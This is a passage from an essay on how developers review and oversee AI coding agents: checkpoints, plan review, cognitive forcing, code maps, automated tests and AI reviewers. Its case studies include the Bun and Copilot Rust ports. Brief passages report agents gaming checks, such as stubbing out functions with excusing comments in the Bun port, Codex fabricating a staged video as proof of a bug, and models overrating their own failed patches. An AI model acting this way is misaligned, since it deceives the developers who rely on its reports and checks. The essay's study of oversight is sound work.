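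Still, one in five respondents often gave an agent access to secrets without looking closely, which is hard to defend. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help. Of the respondents who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and face more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

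Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems, without close review. They may be more careful in general, or seeing what an agent changes may make them warier of what it asks to do next.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is more encouraging, and Anthropic treats it as a sign that people scrutinize plans more than commands. This is plausible because a plan usually arrives once, in ordinary language, before the agent has done work the developer would be reluctant to throw away. It also concerns what the developer wants, which the developer knows better than anyone.

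But plans may also be wrong more often. An agent has to guess at the developer's intentions when it writes a plan, whereas a request to run the tests is nearly always fine. Sending a plan back to add one detail presumably also counts as rejecting it, even if the rest was good. To find out whether people examine plans more closely, researchers would have to plant comparable faults in plans and permission prompts and count how many people catch in each. The 39% does show that developers don't approve everything an agent proposes, so an approval button doesn't by itself make people careless.

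## Would an interface built around review help?

Even if current tools cause little of the overreach, a better-designed one might reduce it. Small trials suggest that well-timed checkpoints save time, and that people understand code better when they have to explain it. But no trial seems to have measured whether a review-oriented interface reduces the number of silent defects that professional developers accept. The argument that it would runs as follows:

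1. A tool's defaults influence how much developers delegate at once.
2. People judge a small piece of work better than a large one.
3. A judgment is worth more before later work depends on it than after everything is finished.
4. Therefore, a tool that divides work into small parts by default, and asks for judgment at well-chosen points, will let fewer faults through, and the savings will outweigh the time spent on review.

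The claim about defaults is the least tested, because no experiment has compared an ordinary agent with one that splits up large tasks unless told not to. There is more evidence about size and timing. The conclusion also includes two predictions, that the tool would reduce faults and that its drawbacks would be worth accepting, and only one of these could hold.

### A password reset with checkpoints

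Suppose the owner of the web shop types "add a password reset" into a tool of this kind. Before starting work, the agent proposes a plan in four parts: storing the reset tokens, sending the email, letting the customer choose a new password, and ending old sessions. Under each part, the plan lists the agent's assumptions, such as a reset link staying valid until somebody uses it. The owner can change that assumption before approving the plan.

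The agent then builds the token storage and stops. A map of the shop's code highlights the areas the agent changed. If it had also rewritten the login page, the owner would notice without opening a diff. Before the last part, the tool asks only whether the shop should log the customer out everywhere after a reset or offer the choice. The tool also saves an undo point before each part. The agent has to work on a copy of the database, because restoring the files wouldn't reverse a change to the real one.

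Parts of this design already exist. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a process in which the user approves each document before the next stage starts, and each task goes to a separate agent with a list of the files it may change. The study follows nine features, only four of them software, so it illustrates the process rather than testing it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that a checkpoint has to be able to stop the work, because a review can record a rejection and still let the work go ahead.

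Checkpoints suit decisions that the agent recognizes but can't make alone. The question about logging out is useful because the answer depends on what the owner wants. Asking whether links should expire would be less useful. An agent that knows enough to ask could simply make them expire, and an owner who has never heard of reset tokens might answer wrongly. Checkpoints do much less for a fault that neither the agent nor the owner has thought of. If the agent hasn't thought of expiry, it won't list an assumption or ask a question about it, and the owner may approve every part.

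### What a check is worth

Take the ten-step task from earlier, in which the agent gets each step right 95% of the time and finishes without a fault about 60% of the time. If a check after each step finds and fixes 60% of the faults, only 2% of steps leave one behind. The chance of a faultless result rises to 0.98^10, or about 82%. In general, it is:

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))^n

Here p is the agent's success rate per step, d is the share of faults that a check finds and fixes, and n is the number of steps. The result depends heavily on d.

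| Share of faults found and fixed | Agent right on 95% of steps | Agent right on 99% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% |
| 9% | 63% | 91% |
| 39% | 73% | 94% |
| 60% | 82% | 96% |
| 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

People fixed 39% of silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, but only 9% when the agent had just completed a task correctly. The 9% comes from only 11 attempts, but it is the more relevant figure because nearly every check follows a success if an agent gets 95% of steps right. Ten checks by someone who fixes only 9% of defects would raise the chance of a faultless result by just three percentage points.

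Finding a failure is also different from fixing it. In the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, agents usually did not fully repair a stage even after receiving a report of the failure.

The calculation doesn't on its own support stopping after every step, though people often use it to argue for that. A developer who reviewed all ten steps at the end, and still found and fixed 60% of the faults, would also reach 82%. Stopping along the way helps only if people find more faults in small pieces, or if correcting a fault early takes less work.

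The evidence on reviewing changes in small pieces is mixed. Reviewers in one experiment did better on a small change than on larger ones, but those in another found no more defects when the researchers split a change in two. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that AI reviewers had more trouble detecting bugs in larger diffs, and that they did better when a bug was visible in the diff than when finding it required looking elsewhere. The latter finding is a reason for caution about splitting, because a fault may then be visible only when two pieces are read together. If the first part of the password reset records that a token has been used, and the third part never checks that record, each diff may seem fine on its own.

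### When to ask

Correcting faults early seems to save time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints during a task with a single check at the end. The 48 participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played a cooking game, in 8 to 16 steps. When participants found a mistake, they identified the first wrong step and the agent redid everything from there.

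Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. They saved about 29% when the mistake came early, made almost no difference when it came in the middle of a task, and added 4.5% when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to consider.

The tool varied how often it stopped for review. For each possible next checkpoint, a program estimated the time a person would need to check the work, plus the time to find, correct and redo any mistake, weighted by how likely a mistake was at each step. It then chose the schedule with the lowest expected total time. In one five-step example, the agent was 70% reliable on the first two steps and at least 85% reliable on the rest. Once the user had confirmed the first step, the best schedule was to check after the second, third and fifth steps.

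Checkpoints interrupt the user, but 81% of participants preferred them and 77% disagreed that they disrupted the task. However, these tasks took about four minutes, and the participants had nothing else to do. A developer may leave a coding agent running for an hour while working on something else. If the agent stops after ten minutes to ask a question, it could sit idle for the other fifty.

The time saving also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Every trial in the comparison contained a mistake, and checkpoints can only add time to a run without one. If they add roughly 12 seconds to such a run, as they did to runs with a late mistake, and save an average of 36 seconds when the agent does make a mistake, they would save time overall only if more than a quarter of runs went wrong. On a ten-step task, that means an agent that gets less than about 97% of steps right. The estimate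 is rough, and the scheduling program would insert fewer checkpoints for a more accurate agent.

The method has a more serious problem when applied to code. It assumes that people can tell whether the work is right by looking at it, and once they confirm a step, it treats every earlier step as correct too. The shop's owner could try the reset page, see it work and confirm the step, and the tool would then treat the reusable token as verified.

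Participants also wanted fewer checkpoints on tasks they considered simple, such as shopping, even though the agent often failed at them. A checkpoint schedule based on actual error rates may therefore feel wrong to the users it protects, which would make it hard to sell.

### Plans that developers can question

The plan is the earliest point at which developers can check an agent's work. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have planning modes, but they present the plan as a block of text, and developers often don't read it closely. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or just approving them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

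Some of this was sensible. One practitioner spent under five minutes on a plan, then read the resulting code line by line. But another admitted that reading a section they had skipped would have saved half an hour during deployment.

Waypoint, which the researchers built in response, lets developers challenge individual assumptions, edit parts of the plan and add conditions that the finished work must meet. The agent then revises the plan, and the developer can see whether the revision addresses each comment. Sixteen developers tried both Waypoint and the ordinary planning modes of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, more of their comments concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. They also reported more control over the work and took longer to review it.

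This is good evidence that layout changes what people pay attention to, but weaker evidence that they end up with better software. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 approved plans and checked whether the code met the commitments developers had added. Code that meets all of them can still contain a fault nobody anticipated.

A better plan is probably worth some extra time, though. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 agent runs by Liu and colleagues, in which suitable plans helped agents resolve more issues and poor plans were worse than no plan. The agents also often departed from their plans. But some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed that the agent had followed the plan, and they put less effort into reviewing the code. Plan approval could therefore let more faults through if developers treat it as a substitute for checking the result.

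### Making people think before they accept

A developer can approve a plan or diff without considering it, however well the tool presents it. Some designers have therefore tried cognitive forcing, which requires people to think before they can accept an AI system's answer.

The best-known experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), used a nutrition task rather than a programming one. The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI offered suggestions, and it recognized the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

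When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people in the forcing groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. The forcing groups picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. People who worked without any AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the forcing groups did no better than the others (57% and 56%).

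Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and the designs they liked least were the ones under which they relied least on wrong answers. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and developers like that may need it least. Users of a coding tool could switch off a feature they disliked, as some Claude Code users already do with permission prompts.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to an AI system's plans. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify what a step in the plan assumed. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

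The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than the "what if" group, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Participants still found the "what if" question more helpful. Developers' opinions of a review feature may therefore be a poor guide to whether it works.

A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, may have swapped right and wrong verdicts. It reports better accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, where the raw results show worse accuracy. It also reports that looking for assumptions cut the odds of an accurate verdict by more than half compared with the control group. If the verdicts were swapped, looking for assumptions actually helped considerably, so it would be premature to call the experiment either a success or a null result.

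The most striking result with programmers comes from a stricter design. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) gave 78 novices a web programming task. One group worked by hand, a second used AI freely, and a third used AI but had to explain the generated code in their own words before adding it to the project. Another model scored each explanation from 1 to 5. Participants needed at least a 3, which required showing why the code worked. Those who scored lower got guiding questions and tried again.

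Both AI groups produced much more working software than the group without AI, and didn't differ significantly from each other. All participants then had 30 minutes to do a maintenance task without AI. In the group that had used AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had explained the code. Participants couldn't have passed this gate by clicking through, which is its main advantage over an approval button.

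The gate would be hard to use at work, though, because it appeared whenever the AI inserted two or more lines, and a coding agent can write thousands in an afternoon. A busy developer could also get past it without understanding the code by asking a second AI for an acceptable explanation. Sankaranarayanan measured whether novices could maintain the code later, not whether they rejected faulty code when they first saw it. For the owner of the web shop, having to explain what happens to a token after its first use might be worthwhile, but having to explain every page template would not be.

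### Maps of the code

A less demanding approach is to show developers where the agent's changes fit into the project. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a diagram that groups code by what it does rather than by file. The diagram highlights the parts the agent is changing, and users can click on a part to read about it or request a change.

The researchers randomly assigned 16 developers to use either the diagram with a chat window or the chat window alone. Both groups had the same agent. The developers completed three tasks, each building on the last, then answered questions about the code.

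| Median result | Diagram and chat | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they built (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Questions about how parts relate (out of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Questions about where code is (out of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Time on first task | 10.1 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Time on second task | 10.3 minutes | 14.5 minutes |
| Time on third task | 9.6 minutes | 11.9 minutes |
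| Mental demand (0 to 6) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the agent (4 to 20) | 17 | 18 |

The groups showed no clear difference on the study's main measure, which was how well participants understood the features they had built. The diagram group did better on questions about relationships and worse on questions about exact locations, but with eight people in each group, either result could be due to chance. If the tradeoff is real, it might still be worthwhile, because a developer can search for a forgotten location.

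The clearest difference was in pace. After the first task, the chat-only group slowed down by a median of 4.5 minutes, while the diagram group barely slowed. This suggests that review features may not have to slow developers down, but Chou and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and looked at many measures, so the result needs to be replicated.

All 48 attempts passed their tests, and the study included no planted faults, so it can't show whether the diagram helps people find any. Every participant in the diagram group admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. They mostly used the diagram to look around, and sent 43 of their 47 requests through the chat window. Slightly lower trust could be a good sign if it led people to check more, but the study doesn't establish that it did.

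Other work on visual tools has the same gap. *CG-Diff* (2026) compares GitHub's review page with one that organizes changes by which functions call each other. The researchers told the seven participants that the study was about how people made sense of a change, not how many problems they found. In *Rasoi* (2026), experienced developers used a map of structural changes on their own projects, with no other tool for comparison. They wanted clearer summaries of what had changed, why, and how it related to their requests.

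More evidence supports attaching explanations to the code itself. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment with Ivie, a tool that displays short explanations beside newly generated code. Programmers answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly with Ivie and 65.0% with a chatbot. But Kaufman and Murali's experiment showed that explanations have to be complete to help.

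### A tool that learns when to ask

A fixed set of checkpoints will annoy some developers and leave others with too little protection. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in based on what the developer has approved before. They first surveyed 21 programmers, nearly all with at least eight years' experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and twelve about losing their understanding of the code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

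Hedwig enforces some rules absolutely, such as a ban on editing a particular folder. A statistical model scores other actions from 0 to 1 using 13 inputs, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions, and the agent's confidence. An action that scores above 0.90 goes ahead silently. One between 0.20 and 0.90 also goes ahead, but Hedwig lists it for later inspection. Hedwig pauses for the developer's approval only when the score is below 0.20.

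The evaluation used simulated developers. For a cautious developer, a separate AI judge decided that 4 of 11 changes needed approval. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, which had written instructions to check before such changes, asked about only two. For a permissive developer, none of the changes needed approval. Hedwig still asked four times, and Claude Code didn't ask at all. Each result comes from a single run, and Shukla and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative.

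If a real developer approves ten changes without reading them, Hedwig will treat each approval as a reason to ask less often, a mistake Salerno and colleagues warned tool makers about. Tests with simulated developers can't reveal this risk. After training on each of three simulated developers, the model also gave the agent's confidence more weight in favor of proceeding. Agents tend to be overconfident about their own patches, so this could remove checks where developers need them most. A safer version would learn from what happened to the code afterwards, such as which approved changes the developer later had to repair.

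### Speed, incentives and better models

More interaction doesn't always improve results. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot worked on similar tasks with Copilot and with OpenHands, a more autonomous agent. The researchers chose problems that existing agents hadn't solved alone. Participants completed 60% of tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot. When they succeeded, they spent 12.5 minutes of their own time with OpenHands and 25.1 with Copilot, but OpenHands took slightly longer in total once the agent's working time was included.

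This is a problem for anyone who wants to return to tools that involve the developer at every step, but less of a problem for a review-oriented agent. Much of Copilot's extra interaction consisted of chores such as installing the right software, which OpenHands did by itself. An agent could do those chores and still stop to ask the developer about decisions. Some of the researchers worked for the company behind OpenHands, and Copilot has since gained its own agent.

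Just over half of the students said they understood Copilot's output better, and participants leaned towards continuing with Copilot even though they had less success with it. They were already used to Copilot, which may explain part of this preference. Together with the popularity of checkpoints in the study by Zhou and colleagues, the preference suggests that some developers will accept a slower tool if it lets them feel in control.

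Companies that sell agents still have reasons to be wary of checkpoints. Customers notice a slower task immediately, but they may never trace a defect back to the tool. Anthropic already presents longer runs between interruptions as a benefit. But several companies have added planning modes, so commercial pressure doesn't rule out every kind of review. Researchers have incentives too, since Waypoint, Vibe-GUIDE and Hedwig were each evaluated by their own developers.

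Better models weaken the case for checking every step. Suppose a task has ten steps, and checking each one takes five minutes and finds and fixes 60% of faults. With an agent that gets 95% of steps right, those 50 minutes of checking raise the chance of a faultless result by 22 percentage points, which is worthwhile if a faulty result would waste more than about four hours. With an agent that gets 99% right, the gain is only six points, and a faulty result would have to waste about 15 hours to justify the checks.

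But developers may respond to a better agent by giving it longer tasks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a 60% chance of finishing 50 steps without a fault, the same as the weaker agent had over ten. Checks that find and fix 60% of faults would again raise this to about 82%, but a developer is unlikely to make all 50 checks attentively. A tool for long tasks would therefore have to limit checks to a few important steps.

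The best candidates for review are decisions that are hard to reverse and choices that depend on the developer's wishes. Many of the misreadings Tang and colleagues found followed a gap in the developer's instructions. A better model will fill more of these gaps correctly, but it can't infer from the shop's code whether the owner wants customers logged out of every device.

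## Can tests and AI reviewers replace human reading?

Review-oriented interfaces depend on a person reviewing the agent's work. Others argue that people can't keep this up at the rate agents now write. If a careful reader gets through 500 lines an hour, reading the 800,000 lines that GitHub recently produced in under four months would take 1,600 hours, or 40 full working weeks. They think developers should instead focus on precise specifications, thorough tests, limits on what the agent can touch, changes that are easy to undo, and AI reviewers.

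### The case against reading every line

Luu makes the boldest case for replacing human reading with tests in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. Luu spent a decade at Centaur, a small processor design company that did no code review by default. Its engineers also wrote almost no tests by hand. About 1,000 machines ran tests constantly, and most of those machines were generating new random tests. Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu estimates that a typical software company, which relies on review, ships bugs perhaps a thousand times as often for its size.

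In randomized testing, or fuzzing, a program generates random inputs and checks that a rule always holds. For the web shop, it could generate sequences such as requesting a reset, following the link, waiting, and following the link again, and check that no token changes a password twice. Such a test would probably expose a reusable token within seconds without anyone reading the code, but somebody has to supply the rule.

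Centaur also had about as many test engineers as designers, and Luu puts testing at roughly 55% of all effort. A team that drops review and keeps whatever tests its agent happens to write has copied Centaur's lack of review without its work on testing. Processors also have an unusually clear standard of correctness, because they have to run existing programs properly, so the method might not transfer to other software. Luu rejects this objection, reporting that the method worked on every kind of software that people suggested as an exception. That is one person's experience, although several others who tried the method also found bugs quickly. Luu still hasn't managed to build a set of agents that keeps improving its own tests without feedback from people or real use.

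Osmani would keep more human review but vary the amount according to what breaks if a change fails, how long the code will be used and how many people have to understand it. A developer working alone on a new project with no users can rely heavily on tests. A shop that holds customers' passwords needs more human review, even if its owner also works alone. Osmani also has agents sort through incoming pull requests on his open-source projects, which lets him focus on the ones that need his attention.

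*Read Less, Steer More*, by Edward Yang (ezyang), is closer to a call for more oversight, despite its title. Yang advises junior programmers who struggle to read so much generated code to direct the agent so closely that it becomes "a really fast typist", since people rarely find it hard to read what they have just written. Yang also wants beginners to switch off automatic acceptance for a while and read every edit. This is incremental delegation with the effort moved earlier. It suits a developer who knows what the code should look like, but the shop's owner wouldn't know what directions to give.

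### Two rewrites too long to read

Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of Bun's code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the new version passed every test after 11 days and about $165,000 of model use. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

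Sumner split the enormous request into stages. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then tried the process on three files before moving on to the other 1,445. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two more looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once. They then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and worked through the failing tests.

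Those tests made it possible to check the work. They were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same suite could run against both versions. It made over a million individual checks on each main platform. The agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and Sumner confirmed by hand that the suite was really running.

Sumner also supervised the agents closely, mostly by watching for patterns in their behavior rather than reading every line. When the agents had to make the code compile, for instance, they started replacing broken functions with empty placeholders and writing long comments to excuse their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behavior stopped within hours. A person who didn't understand the code might have seen only the error count falling.

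By July 8, the team had fixed all 19 faults it knew the port had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, but Rust leaves debug assertions out of released builds. One debug assertion contained a step that updated web pages during development, so the feature worked in the developers' builds but broke in the released ones. An agent also left in a placeholder number that cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the lower limit.

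These silent defects had passed the compiler, two AI reviewers and a million checks. Nineteen is still a small number for about 780,000 lines of Rust, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. But the count predates the stable release, so it excludes anything ordinary users found later.

The port passed its tests after the 11 days, but it wasn't yet a finished product. The stable release came on August 20, 14 weeks after the Rust code joined the main version (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). In July, Lockwood (2026) noted in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that open pull requests from Bun's own bot had nearly doubled in 18 days, to 2,475. In August, a frustrated user put the project's total open pull requests above 5,000 and listed several missed release dates (Piirainen, *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*). Open pull requests aren't defects, and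 the release included many new features, so repairs to the port can't explain the whole delay.

The port has worked reasonably well in real use. Claude Code switched to it in June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. By late October, Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for other companies' software, was offering its customers Bun 1.4.4 (Allam, 2026, *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*). One developer's upgrade log lists four things that stopped working in 1.4, but some or all may be intended changes (エンジニアノート, 2026, *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ*).

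GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent more gradually. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of that size wasn't affordable before agents. The rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000 of model use. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) explains that the team replaced the old TypeScript code in 128 pull requests, using an interface that let both languages run in one program, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Each new piece therefore had to work in a product people were already using, and if something broke, the latest piece was the most likely cause.

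If these pull requests contained all the Rust, they averaged about 6,250 lines, more than 15 times the 400-line maximum recommended after the Cisco study. According to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026), Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but no person read all of it. Jovanović also thinks the popular story of one engineer and a team of agents gives those teammates too little credit. GitHub's benchmarks show that the new software is several times faster, but they don't measure how many faults the rewrite introduced.

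The two projects differ in whether they split up the port. Sumner did everything at once because a gradual port needs temporary code to join the old and new parts. A fast port also avoids a common problem described in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, where a rewrite drags on because the old version keeps gaining features. Delegating in increments therefore isn't always safer, at least when the tests already cover the whole program.

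Other developers have kept tighter control over large ports. Willison (2026) quotes one who moved about 25,000 lines of the Ladybird browser to Rust in two weeks, using hundreds of small prompts. The old and new code had to produce byte-for-byte identical output, and the developer reported no regressions. Danjou, who could not write Rust, ported software to it in pull requests of a few hundred lines. Generating the code would have taken a few days, but reading every diff stretched the project to between three weeks and a month.

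All four ports had an old program that defined the right answer, so the model, in Danjou's words, "doesn't get to decide what correct means". The web shop has no old password reset to compare with the new one. Companies also tend to publicize ports that succeed, and both Anthropic and GitHub sell coding agents. These cases therefore show that very large delegations can work, but not how often.

### A healthcare platform without an engineer

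The rival view faces a harder test when nobody on the project can read the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used Claude Code to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handles scheduling, payroll, help with note-taking, and less visible jobs such as backups and access control. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and, where they could, checked her account against six months of project records.

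She developed her controls through trial and error. The agent began each session by rereading a rulebook of past lessons, and she approved its approach before it wrote anything. Tests then ran, a separate agent reviewed the change without access to the first agent's conversation, and she tried the result on a private copy of the platform. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies without showing any of them the others' answers. The agents had no access to live data, and no change went live without her approval.

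She could judge a scheduling page by using it, but the clearest failures were in things she couldn't see. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if 40 of 100 checks crashed and the other 60 passed, it would show 100%. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

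The operator told Ferris and Bonilla, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To check a test, she had the fault recreated and confirmed that the test failed. The incidents also suggest asking of any automated check whether it measures the result that matters, whether it ran, whether missing results stay visible, and whether it can do damage when it is wrong.

Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with 84 items from four outside security and privacy references, which nobody had consulted when building the checks. The checks covered 69 items (82%), which is impressive for someone who couldn't have written the platform herself. But this coverage shows only that a relevant check existed for each of those items, not that it would catch a real fault.

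One case can show that such a project is possible and some of the ways it goes wrong, but not how often similar projects succeed or whether this workflow produced fewer defects than another would have. Ferris and Bonilla also don't claim that the platform is secure or meets health-privacy law. The operator was overreaching, by the definition used here, whenever she relied on a backup she had no way to check. Her later controls let her check some of that work without learning to read code.

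### What AI reviewers catch

In the Bun port, AI reviewers caught faults in code that looked correct. In one case, the program gave a library some memory to free later and then freed the memory itself. The code compiled, but the reviewer spotted the problem from the diff alone. These catches don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the reviewers missed.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex left on pull requests in 341 Python projects. Developers accepted about 37,500 of some 53,000 comments (71%). When they rejected a comment and explained why, the most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or that they had written the code that way on purpose.

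A comment counted as accepted if a person marked it as resolved or said they had dealt with it. Developers can mark a comment as resolved just to clear the page, so the 71% acceptance rate may be too high. Cynthia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 60–70% of AI comments stayed unresolved, so the rate depends on the setting or the method. Neither figure counts the faults that AI reviewers missed, so a tool that made very few comments could still have a high acceptance rate.

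It is risky to rely on a model to review its own work. Epoch AI's trial found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Even fresh copies of a model overrated its failed patches in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, though less often when told to look for bugs first. A fresh session is therefore not enough by itself. Bun's reviewers had both safeguards, since they saw only the diff and had orders to assume it was wrong. (Anthropic's command classifier had an easier job, because it didn't have to decide whether a program was correct.)

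Adding more reviewers helps less if they share blind spots. Suppose each reviewer finds 60% of faults. If each misses faults independently of the others, the share that gets past all of them falls quickly as their number grows. Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model that cannot detect a fifth of all faults, and each copy finds 75% of the rest. Each still finds 60% overall, but at least a fifth of all faults get past the group, however many reviewers it has.

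| Number of reviewers | Faults missed with no shared blind spots | Faults missed when a fifth are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 4 | 3% | 20% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a fifth copy of the same model may add almost nothing, while a different kind of check could add a lot. The healthcare platform's reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that built it, and Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the reviewers may have shared the builder's blind spots. A model from another company might have different ones. Randomized tests don't depend on a reviewer noticing anything, and Luu found that they usually turned up more bugs, with fewer false alarms, than asking a model to look for bugs.

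### Tests that repeat the mistake

Tests written by an agent can reflect its misunderstanding in two ways. First, the agent may work out the expected answer from faulty code. If it reads a billing function that ignores refunds, it may write a test that expects the wrong total, and the faulty code will pass it. Ferris and Bonilla cite research by Dong Huang and colleagues showing that the tests models write are less accurate and catch fewer bugs when the prompt contains incorrect code.

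The second is that the agent may miss a requirement entirely, leaving it out of both the code and the tests. If the shop's agent misses the requirement that a token can't be reused, for example, every test it writes could pass with a reusable token. Recreating a fault on purpose, as the healthcare operator did, reveals tests that are too weak to catch it, but this only works for faults someone has already thought of.

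Luu reports that programmers who care about testing rate the tests that models write by default as between worthless and marginally useful. One compiler engineer described them as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". People who had barely tested before were much happier, which makes sense because even mediocre tests are better than none. Luu was writing about mid-2026 models, and newer ones may do better.

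Evidence that an agent produces on request can also mislead. In 2025, Luu asked Codex to prove which change had introduced a bug, and it produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and discovered that the video came from an artificial setup designed to show that result.

Taking the requirements from another source partly solves this problem. The shop's owner could give OWASP's password reset guidance to a second agent and have it write tests without seeing the first agent's code. The owner wouldn't need to know the rules for tokens, but would still have to know that the guidance exists and make sure the tests ran.

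### Which tasks still need human understanding

Automated checks can replace most line-by-line reading when something independent of the agent defines the right answer, the checks cover most of what matters, and the team can easily undo a mistake. Ports fit this description best, as do speed improvements that must leave a program's output unchanged. Even then, somebody has to understand the work well enough to notice when agents satisfy a check in the wrong way, as they did with the empty placeholders in Bun.

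New features are harder to check automatically because a person has to decide what a feature should do before a test can confirm that it works that way. An agent can suggest requirements, and published standards cover many common ones. But when a requirement depends on what the owner wants, a second model's answer is also only a guess.

Ordinary use doesn't reveal some important properties, such as whether a backup works or whether one customer can open another's account. These need a direct test of the result, and choosing one takes some knowledge of how the system can fail. The test for a backup is to restore it, which the healthcare operator could have asked for without reading any code.

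Passing tests also don't show that code will be easy to change. Maganti's first version of syntaqlite had more than 500 tests, but its design was bad enough to throw away. Bun largely avoided this problem because the port kept the old structure, and Sumner says that anyone who understood the Zig code can follow the Rust. A team adding something new has no familiar structure, so at least one person needs to understand the design if the code is to last.

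On this basis, very little of the password reset needs human reading. Nobody has to study the page templates or the wording of the email. Besides being tested, the few dozen lines that create, check and cancel tokens are worth a careful read by someone who knows how these features fail. If the owner doesn't know, someone else should read them.
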